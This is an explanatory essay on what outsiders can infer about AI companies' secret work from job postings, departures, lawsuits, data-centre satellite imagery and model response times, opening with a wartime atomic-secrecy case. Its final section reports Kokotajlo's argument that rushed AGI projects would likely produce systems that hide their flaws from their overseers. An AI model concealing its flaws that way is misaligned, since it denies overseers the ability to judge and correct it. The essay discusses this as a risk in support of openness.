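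On 8 March an agent of the Counter-Intelligence Corps visited Campbell, who lectured him on the long public history of atomic research. In California, other agents recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him. Cartmill boasted that nobody had given him any scientific facts, but when an agent challenged this in May, Cartmill produced Campbell's letters. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Death dust, 1941* that the investigators found nothing compromising and that few of the story's specifics are true. Cartmill stressed that the main difficulty was separating uranium-235, but Benford (1995) writes in *Old Legends* that the bomb Cartmill described would not have worked.

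An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium, still thought the story was dangerous because it gathered scattered public facts in one place. Campbell received a stern letter telling him to follow the censors' request.

Hackaday's *Predicting The A-Bomb* (2024) repeats a rumour that Campbell had noticed a surge of subscribers moving to New Mexico and guessed that something was going on there. Participants in a Straight Dope message board discussion, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, searched memoirs, fan magazines and histories for its origin and found no source from the war years. Berger (1984) and Robert Silverberg both used released government files to write about the investigation, and neither mentions the rumour. An author then working on a book about Campbell told one participant that he thought the anecdote was apocryphal.

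The addresses are another problem for the story. Civilian scientists at Los Alamos received their mail at P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, according to Linn's Stamp News, so their forms should not have named the laboratory. Many readers sharing one Santa Fe box might have looked even stranger, but nobody has shown that Campbell saw such forms. By 1949 magazines were reporting unusually large sales of *Astounding* at Oak Ridge, which suggests that atomic workers read it but not that Campbell, its editor, drew any conclusion during the war. He had a good opportunity to tell the story when *The New Yorker* interviewed him about the bomb in August 1945, but a participant in *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* who had a copy of the interview found nothing in it to support the claim.

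Officials worried about this kind of inference. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that they told his group not to use the Princeton station to buy train tickets to New Mexico, because it was small and a run of such sales would stand out. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else obeyed, he could safely buy his there. The clerk had noticed the crates the group was shipping to New Mexico and concluded that they were all for him.

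Campbell had tried to work out who was doing atomic research. In a July 1941 article for the magazine *PIC*, he correctly identified Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as scientists trying to harness atomic power. Wellerstein thinks this was just a good guess, because Urey was the obvious expert on separating isotopes and Lawrence was famous for his particle accelerators. Campbell also placed Niels Bohr at Princeton, but Bohr was in occupied Denmark.

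### What job postings show

AI companies publish part of their staffing plans in job postings because they need applicants. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined for Epoch AI the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They do not give the total number of postings or explain how they categorized them. OpenAI's 21 roles for developing its own chips made up 3% of its listings, which implies that it had roughly 700 listings in total.

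Sales and related work had become the largest category of vacancies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over a year, its share rose from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up only 7% of vacancies at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic, but this does not show that either company had few researchers or was losing them. Much of the growth was in jobs helping customers put AI to use, and Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers were struggling to do so.

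The postings revealed the most about new products. Fifteen of OpenAI's roles concerned a consumer device, apparently portable and battery-powered, with a camera, its own chip and AI models that run on the device. Two jobs in Singapore suggested a move toward manufacturing. Outsiders already knew that OpenAI planned a device because it had publicly bought the designer Jony Ive's hardware company in 2025, but the postings indicated some of its features. DeepMind's nine robotics roles pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

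The job postings came closest to revealing a research method when they described work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds practice environments at scale and another that builds very realistic ones for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to train models with simulators, artificial feedback and self-play, in which a model practises against itself. A competitor could learn from these postings where the companies were putting effort, but not how they designed the rewards or whether the training worked.

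Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, applied the same approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They explain their coding rules mainly for required experience, where they used the lower end of any range. American developers asked for 5.5 years on average and Chinese developers for 1.6. The study gives two different rules for postings that state no requirement, counting them as zero years in one note and leaving most of them out in another. Among postings that gave a figure, the averages were 5.5 years for American developers and 3.4 for Chinese ones, so the choice of rule affects the size of the gap but not its direction.

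ByteDance advertised for a specialist to speed up its models using Nvidia's software, and said it would favour applicants for another role who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. This is strong evidence that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia chips and is exploring alternatives, but it does not show how much it uses each kind. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their best guess is that Chinese companies often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training a big model. Z.ai boasted in a posting that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than the company's largest. The postings did not show whether Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which would be a way around American export controls.

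The findings about business strategy are easier to check. Most of Z.ai's sales and marketing roles involved selling to organisations, whereas MiniMax's were mostly in marketing. Revenue figures fit this pattern. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on its customers' infrastructure, while MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue from consumer products.

| Company | What it advertised | What this exposed | What stayed hidden |
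|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 roles for a consumer device | Product plans, including some features | Launch date, price and final design |
| OpenAI | 21 roles for its own chips | Resources | How many chips it will have, and when |
| Anthropic | Roles building practice environments | The direction of its research | The training recipe and its results |
| xAI | 27 roles preparing human data | Resources: it labels data in-house | What it trains models to do with the data |
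| ByteDance | Roles for Nvidia and for Chinese chips | Resources | How much it uses each |
| DeepSeek | A data-centre role in Inner Mongolia | Resources | The size of the site |
| Z.ai | Sales roles aimed at organisations | Commercial plans | Which contracts it will win |

None of these postings gives away a method that another company could copy. They also cannot show how many people a company employs or will hire, because a single listing may lead to ten hires or none. A lack of postings is also weak evidence that a company isn't doing a kind of work. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated roles for human data labellers at the other three American developers, which also rely on such work but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. Postings may become less informative as competitors pay more attention to them, because companies can approach prized researchers privately and misleading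 advertisements cost almost nothing.

### Departures and new teams as signals

In June 2025 Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and quickly recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An internal memo by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, soon reached the press. It listed what 11 of the recruits had worked on, including OpenAI's reasoning models. This was good evidence that Meta wanted to build better reasoning models. Its main competitors already sold such models, so the memo showed that Meta was trying to catch up but didn't reveal any new technique.

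A cluster of departures is harder to interpret. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, two of them within about a day of each other. Founders may leave because the research has stalled, because they have quarrelled with the chief executive, or because they want to start their own company. In January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI, and the two companies described the circumstances differently.

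AI researchers change jobs so often that outsiders can usually infer little from a single departure. A whole specialised team leaving is stronger evidence, especially if its members all go to the same place or a competitor starts hiring people with the same unusual skill. Even then, outsiders learn what the company is working on but seldom whether it has succeeded.

### Know-how that moves with people

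Someone who changes jobs carries knowledge to the new employer even if no outsider notices the move. Much of this is legal, because people can't be expected to forget their general skills. A recruit can also save a company months of work without describing a secret, by showing no interest in an approach that failed at their last company. The knowledge can also mislead, as when French physicists brought their commitment to heavy water to Britain in 1940.

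Developers pay a great deal for such people. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. The next month Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, without buying the company. These sums reflect more than the value of know-how, since Google also gained talented staff and kept them from OpenAI, which had been trying to buy Windsurf.

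California law makes it easy for researchers to move between AI companies. The state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly every contract that restricts someone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business, a rule that dates from 1872. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 California has also treated non-compete clauses as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other within days.

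In some places, employers can delay a researcher's move to a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. A year is long enough for many technical secrets to lose their value, but paying skilled researchers not to work for that long is expensive.

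Californian companies cannot, without legal risk, make up for the state's ban on non-compete agreements by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010 Apple, Google and four other companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle the employees' own lawsuit.

### Trade-secret suits between AI companies

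Despite the ban on non-compete clauses, non-disclosure agreements still bind employees who leave, and their former employer can sue them for theft of trade secrets. But under the federal trade-secrets law of 2016, a judge cannot restrict someone's new job merely because of what they know. The company needs evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, which is much easier to find if they copied files.

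In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it recruited xAI's staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI ran its data centres.

Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. The complaint described what the departing employees had allegedly done, but in her view it did not adequately allege that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets or used any. A company that loses staff to a competitor may never see the evidence it needs, because the competitor does its research in private.

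In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded well over a thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. The uploads left prosecutors a long trail of documents. An engineer who had only remembered the most useful ideas would have been far harder to catch or convict.

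The law therefore protects artefacts and written methods better than methods people remember. As in the *Progressive* case, a lawsuit can also draw attention to the information it is meant to protect.

### How much do insiders know?

Insiders' freedom to change jobs matters less if they know few important technical secrets. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders try to measure an insider's advantage with a thought experiment. Buck imagines choosing between a job at a frontier developer and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some number of months from now. He asks how many months would make the two equally useful for making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months, and he says the company staff he has asked give similar answers.

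Buck and Anders think the most useful things insiders privately know are how companies train models to behave safely and how far particular colleagues can be trusted under pressure. They rank early knowledge of capabilities second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model internal for about ten months, but competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. They rank knowledge of algorithms and model design last. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models despite being trained with less compute and worse data, which suggests to Buck that the leading companies have little "secret sauce".

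There have been exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the finding about training data in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper before DeepMind published it. OpenAI was also secretive at first about training models to reason in steps. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about this.

The opposite view is that tacit know-how matters most. This is the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. In a classic 1974 study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no team had succeeded from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. An engineer who has trained large models may similarly know which warning signs to ignore, or which small experiments give results that won't hold at full size. RAND's security experts,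 too, considered people the most serious source of leaks.

Buck and RAND's experts disagree partly because Buck wants to know what would help someone make AI safer, whereas the experts asked what an adversary could steal and use. A trick that makes training 20% cheaper might be very valuable to a competitor but useless to a safety researcher. Buck also talks to company staff all the time, so a less well-connected outsider would gain more from joining a company than he would.

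The Chinese job postings offer some indirect evidence against the strongest claims about the importance of tacit know-how. If only veterans of leading laboratories could train good models, a company that recruits many people straight from university should struggle. DeepSeek's chief executive says it "hires on ability, not experience", yet Buck and Anders recall that its V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

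However, a few experienced people may be enough to teach the rest of the staff, and the postings do not show who already works at a company. Developers of open-weight models have probably also relied on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Buck and Anders concede that this makes these developers' algorithms look closer to the leaders' than they are. Distillation lets a company copy some of a rival's results without hiring anyone who knows how the rival got them. Tacit know-how probably matters more to a company trying to take the lead than to one content to follow several months behind.

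### If AI systems replace much of the research staff

Outsiders would learn less about a company's research from its hiring if AI systems did most of that research. Research roles were already a small share of the jobs OpenAI and Anthropic advertised in March 2026, and those postings could disappear without the research slowing down. An outsider could not easily tell whether the cause was automation, a hiring freeze or private recruitment. Large job cuts would attract attention, but a company could describe them as an ordinary efficiency drive, or avoid them by moving researchers to other teams. Advertisements for people to build or guard data centres might then be more informative than those for researchers.

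Fewer people would also carry know-how from one company to another. An AI system cannot accept a job at a competitor, and its owner can record everything it does, restrict what each copy sees and erase its memory. But the few remaining researchers would probably understand far more of the whole project than a typical researcher does now, so losing even one to a competitor could be much more damaging.

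Automation would also move some know-how from people's heads into files. The company would have the trained model, its instructions, and complete logs of failed experiments. A thief who copied all of these would get much of what a competitor can now obtain only by hiring a team and waiting for it to settle in. Companies would then have less reason to fear resignations and more reason to fear theft.

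Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, while competition forces quick releases. They think it could then grow sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release its best model, and gossip might dry up. Two months of private knowledge would also give insiders a larger advantage, because more would happen in that time. California's SB 53 already provides a partial remedy by requiring the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials would receive those summaries even if a company stopped hiring researchers and no staff left.

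## What do compute purchases, data centres and product behaviour reveal?

A company that automates its research can manage with fewer people, but it still needs chips. The largest AI data centres can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and buildings that large are hard to hide from satellites. An outsider can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, then the number of chips inside, then the largest model those chips could train. The estimate becomes less certain at each step, and it never shows what the chips are doing.

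### From cooling fans to a training run

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation. Its analysts find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images. They tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally has to apply for an air quality permit, which gives the number and capacity of the generators. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, though the largest new sites increasingly have less backup.

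Cooling is the most useful clue because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features visible from above, such as the number and width of a unit's fans, to predict how much heat the unit can remove.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model predicts that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit for the site gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the prediction.

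The analysts next estimate IT power, the most that the servers and networking equipment can draw. It is somewhat lower than cooling capacity because lighting and power supplies also produce heat. For a Google site, they assume that each megawatt of IT power requires 1.2 MW of peak facility power and between 1 and 1.2 MW of cooling capacity. Dividing the cooling capacity of 210.5 MW by the midpoint, 1.1, gives an IT power of 191 MW.

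To compare different chips, the analysts count H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the whole campus at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. At that rate, the building would hold about 161,000 H100-equivalents.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10^15 of these a second in the number format that most leading developers use for training. Suppose a developer devoted the building to one run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and achieved 40% of peak speed. The total would be:

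161,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 10^27 FLOP

That is about twice the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The analysts expect 80% of their IT-power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table applies that range throughout the calculation. The last row also varies the assumed length and speed of the run, from 60 days at 30% of peak speed to 120 days at 50%.

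| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 137 MW | 191 MW | 268 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 115,000 | 161,000 | 225,000 |
| Training compute, 90 days at 40% | 0.7 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Training compute, with run length and speed also uncertain | 0.4 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^27 |

The high figure in the last row is more than six times the low one. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the table does not account for uncertainty about which chips Google installed.

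The factor of 1.4 may be optimistic too. The cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but the analysts had adjusted the model using those same figures. The model can also fail badly if someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

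### The same power can supply very different amounts of compute

Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Its estimates for six sites show why power alone is a poor guide to compute.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
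| Oracle, Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei, Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

Amazon's site has the most power but ranks third in compute, because its Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's latest. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply that Huawei's chips provide less than 40% as much compute per megawatt as those at Abilene. An observer who assumed Horinger used Nvidia chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about two and a half. Job postings like ByteDance's can help identify the chips.

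The sites in the tracker hold an estimated 45% of the world's working AI compute, but the true share could be from 30% to 78%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of compute. Specialists also disagree about the largest sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that Amazon's New Carlisle site would be the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

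Any list of data centres soon goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Checking company claims against photographs

Satellite images are more reliable for checking what a company has built than for estimating what it can compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, said it had finished the steel structures for a planned 100 MW data centre. An image from 18 days earlier showed that workers had not yet laid all the foundations. Images from May and June showed them still covering the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

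Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company had also said the site would be working by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the first phase would end in December 2026, a date the images supported.

Photographs helped to expose a possible breach of the rules at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone could compare the number of turbines with the number of permits without estimating what the turbines powered.

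Estimating the site's power was harder. The cooling model gave 200 to 500 MW, while the local utility's published plans came to 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists also estimated that a new substation could supply about 150 MW, based on its size. That estimate was correct, but it was not a blind test because the utility had published the figure months before the image.

Satellite images are of limited use to someone who doesn't already know where to look, because many data centres resemble other industrial buildings. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Clouds can also hide a site, and a recent detailed image can cost several thousand dollars.

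### What filings and contracts disclose

Public companies must disclose their finances, and their filings can reveal a customer they do not name. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

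The same document uses a filing by CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, to estimate how much of Meta's contracted capacity was running. CoreWeave had announced a contract with Meta worth $14.2 billion until the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion. Two customers provided 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer provided more than 10%. The two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, a rate of $800 million a year. Most of the promised capacity was therefore probably not yet running.

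Contracts can also show who uses a data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which now owns xAI (renamed SpaceXAI). According to SpaceX's prospectus, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal is strong evidence that Anthropic badly needed compute, but it does not show what Anthropic needed it for.

Customs records helped researchers detect trade that the parties may have wanted to hide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips. Two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods only pass through a port.

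Nvidia is much too large for Alchian's share-price method to work, but companies now spend so much on compute that investors expect them to explain the spending.

### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) combines this kind of evidence into estimates for five developers. The figures are for the end of 2025 and cover both research and serving customers.

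| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's total, and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo, checked against a known site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's total, and a rough estimate of the laboratory's share |
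| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its Colossus sites in Memphis |

SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because most of its compute was in two buildings that outsiders had studied closely. Google and Meta own far more compute, but they also use it to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Google rents much of it out. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running and that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of them. Most of the uncertainty about DeepMind's compute comes from that share, which satellite images cannot show.

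The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, and the analysts converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales. They separately estimated 1.64 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on rented compute. The two methods agreed less well for 2024, when the spending-based estimate was about a third higher.

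Anthropic's figure depends partly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small, but Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller share. The two measures may differ because Anthropic paid less for its chips, or rented many of them late in the year. The Indiana site offers a partial check, since it held about 470,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic was probably its main user. Anthropic's total must therefore have been at least in the hundreds of thousands.

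These estimates were also more than eight months old when Epoch AI published them. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. At that rate, OpenAI would have had more than twice the compute shown in the table by September 2026.

### What response times suggest about a model's design

Compute estimates reveal almost nothing about method, but anyone who pays to use a product can infer part of its design from its behaviour. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI measured how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude 5 models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths.

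The test depends on attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. With full attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the comparisons. Some newer designs make far fewer comparisons. Reading a very long prompt takes up most of the wait before an answer starts, so the wait should show how quickly the work grows with prompt length.

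The researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, mostly text from old books, and asked for a one-word reply with the model's reasoning turned off. They changed a 16-digit number in each prompt so that the companies' computers could not reuse earlier work on the text after it. They also shuffled the order, so that a busy period would not slow only the long prompts. Then they fitted a curve:

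wait = a + bx + cx²

Here x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. The wait grows in a straight line if c is zero, but if c is positive, each extra token adds more delay than the one before.

| Model | Requests | Estimate of c | 95% range for c | Extra wait per 10,000 tokens, at 100,000 | Extra wait per 10,000 tokens, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
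| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

The estimates of extra waiting time for the Claude models assume a linear relationship, which is reasonable for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's response times varied so much that its estimated range includes both zero and Terra's 8.0, so the test cannot show whether it differs from OpenAI's models. The evidence about Anthropic's design therefore comes almost entirely from Sonnet 5.

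Epoch AI infers that Claude relies much less than GPT on full attention to handle long prompts. Pricing is consistent with this, since OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. However, companies may set prices for other reasons.

Even if the inference is right, it does not show which technique Anthropic uses. Developers of open-weight models have published several possibilities. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, for example, use a kind of attention that needs less computation in three of every four layers, and other models apply attention to only part of the earlier text. Anthropic could also be assigning more chips to longer prompts, which would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

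Repeating the test can show when a company changes something. For GPT-6 Sol, c was 11.7, about the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but for GPT-6.1 Sol it was 4.8. The newer model took about a second longer to answer the shortest prompts and about two seconds less to answer the longest. A competitor could infer that OpenAI had probably changed how the model handles long prompts, and would then know where to direct its own research.

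### GPT-5 and the trend that misled outsiders

Until 2025, outsiders could estimate the training compute of OpenAI's next major model from past releases, because each whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

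Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change of method. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to do better at particular tasks. Around September 2024, new techniques for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive. The group roughly estimates that a developer could use them to match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

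OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data, and competitors were gaining on it. OpenAI instead released a smaller model sooner.

Anyone who followed OpenAI's spending would also have been misled. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the compute for its main new model probably fell. Much of the money went to experiments rather than the final training of models, as did most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

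A count of OpenAI's chips would have given some reason to doubt the trend. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and customers. Josh You thought that would have been "pretty irresponsible". But the count could not have shown that a method needing less compute existed.

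The figure for GPT-5 is itself an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training of closed models has been scarce since early 2025, which has made such estimates harder. Grok 4 may be the largest known training run only because outsiders know so little about later ones.

### Rented chips, linked sites and better algorithms

Compute estimates are most useful for ruling things out. At the rate in the Omaha example, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take about two and a half years, so nobody could have completed one in that building in a few months. But the limit applies only to that building. According to OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, the company trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters of chips because no single one was large enough. To estimate the upper limit on what a company can train, an outsider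 would have to find all the sites it could link together.

Renting makes it harder to tell from outside which developer is using a data centre. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents passed from one developer to another without new construction, so a satellite image could not have shown the change. Many such arrangements are secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, the tracker lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user.

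A data centre's purpose is equally hard to determine. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. A company with a popular product would need a huge new data centre even if it had no secret model, so the data centre is almost no evidence that such a model exists.

Efficiency gains also reduce the compute a secret project needs. If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited in RAND's report, after two years a developer would need only an eighth as much compute for the same performance. A site too small for a dangerous capability today might then be large enough, without looking any different from above.

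### Who can see more than the public

The owner of a rented data centre knows far more than a satellite analyst. It has to know who the customer is and how many chips they are using to send a bill. It can probably also tell a long training run, which keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, from users' requests, which rise and fall during the day. Some owners compete with their customers. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which both develop their own models. Contracts may limit what an owner can examine or pass on, but Anthropic cannot easily hide the size of its operations from either company. The owner still wouldn't learn from the amount of computing whether the resulting model was any good. GPT-4.5, for example, was a very large project that many people found disappointing.

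Chip makers know what they sold and to whom. Nvidia's remark about an unnamed AI company shows that it can also trace some of its chips through cloud providers to the developers that use them. Nvidia may lose track of chips when a buyer resells them, which is how smugglers evade export controls.

Governments can combine records that outsiders see only in part, such as export licences, tax returns and customs declarations, and can order companies to answer questions. Local utilities know a site's power supply exactly. In Memphis, the utility knew that xAI had asked for another 150 MW before anyone could photograph the finished substation.

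Satellite heat images may soon help the public tell whether a finished data centre is running, which ordinary photographs rarely show. On 30 March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

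## When does silence do more harm than publication?

A satellite image can show that a data centre is running, but not that a model there has learned to do something dangerous. The public hears about a dangerous capability only if the developer announces it or somebody leaks it. Critics of silence argue that outsiders cannot check a danger they have not heard of, that defenders cannot prepare for it, and that companies hiding their strongest systems avoid the pressure that publicity would bring. Supporters of silence reply that some findings help attackers and competitors sooner than they help anyone else.

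### Dangers that outsiders cannot check

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secrecy. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who refused to promise never to criticise the company. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies now announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear public alarm, competitors and being shut down. Few people would need to know, because the AI would do much of the research.

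A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few systems that try to hide their flaws. A single failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than its overseers and had wide access. He thinks a small group would most likely trust a system that did not deserve it. Even a safe system would give the group enough power to tempt its members to abuse it.

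The argument for openness is weakest on how much outsiders would improve the group's judgement. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but he does not explain the figure, and he concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. Publication also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot survey of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but it suggests that outsiders often leave published safety claims unchecked.

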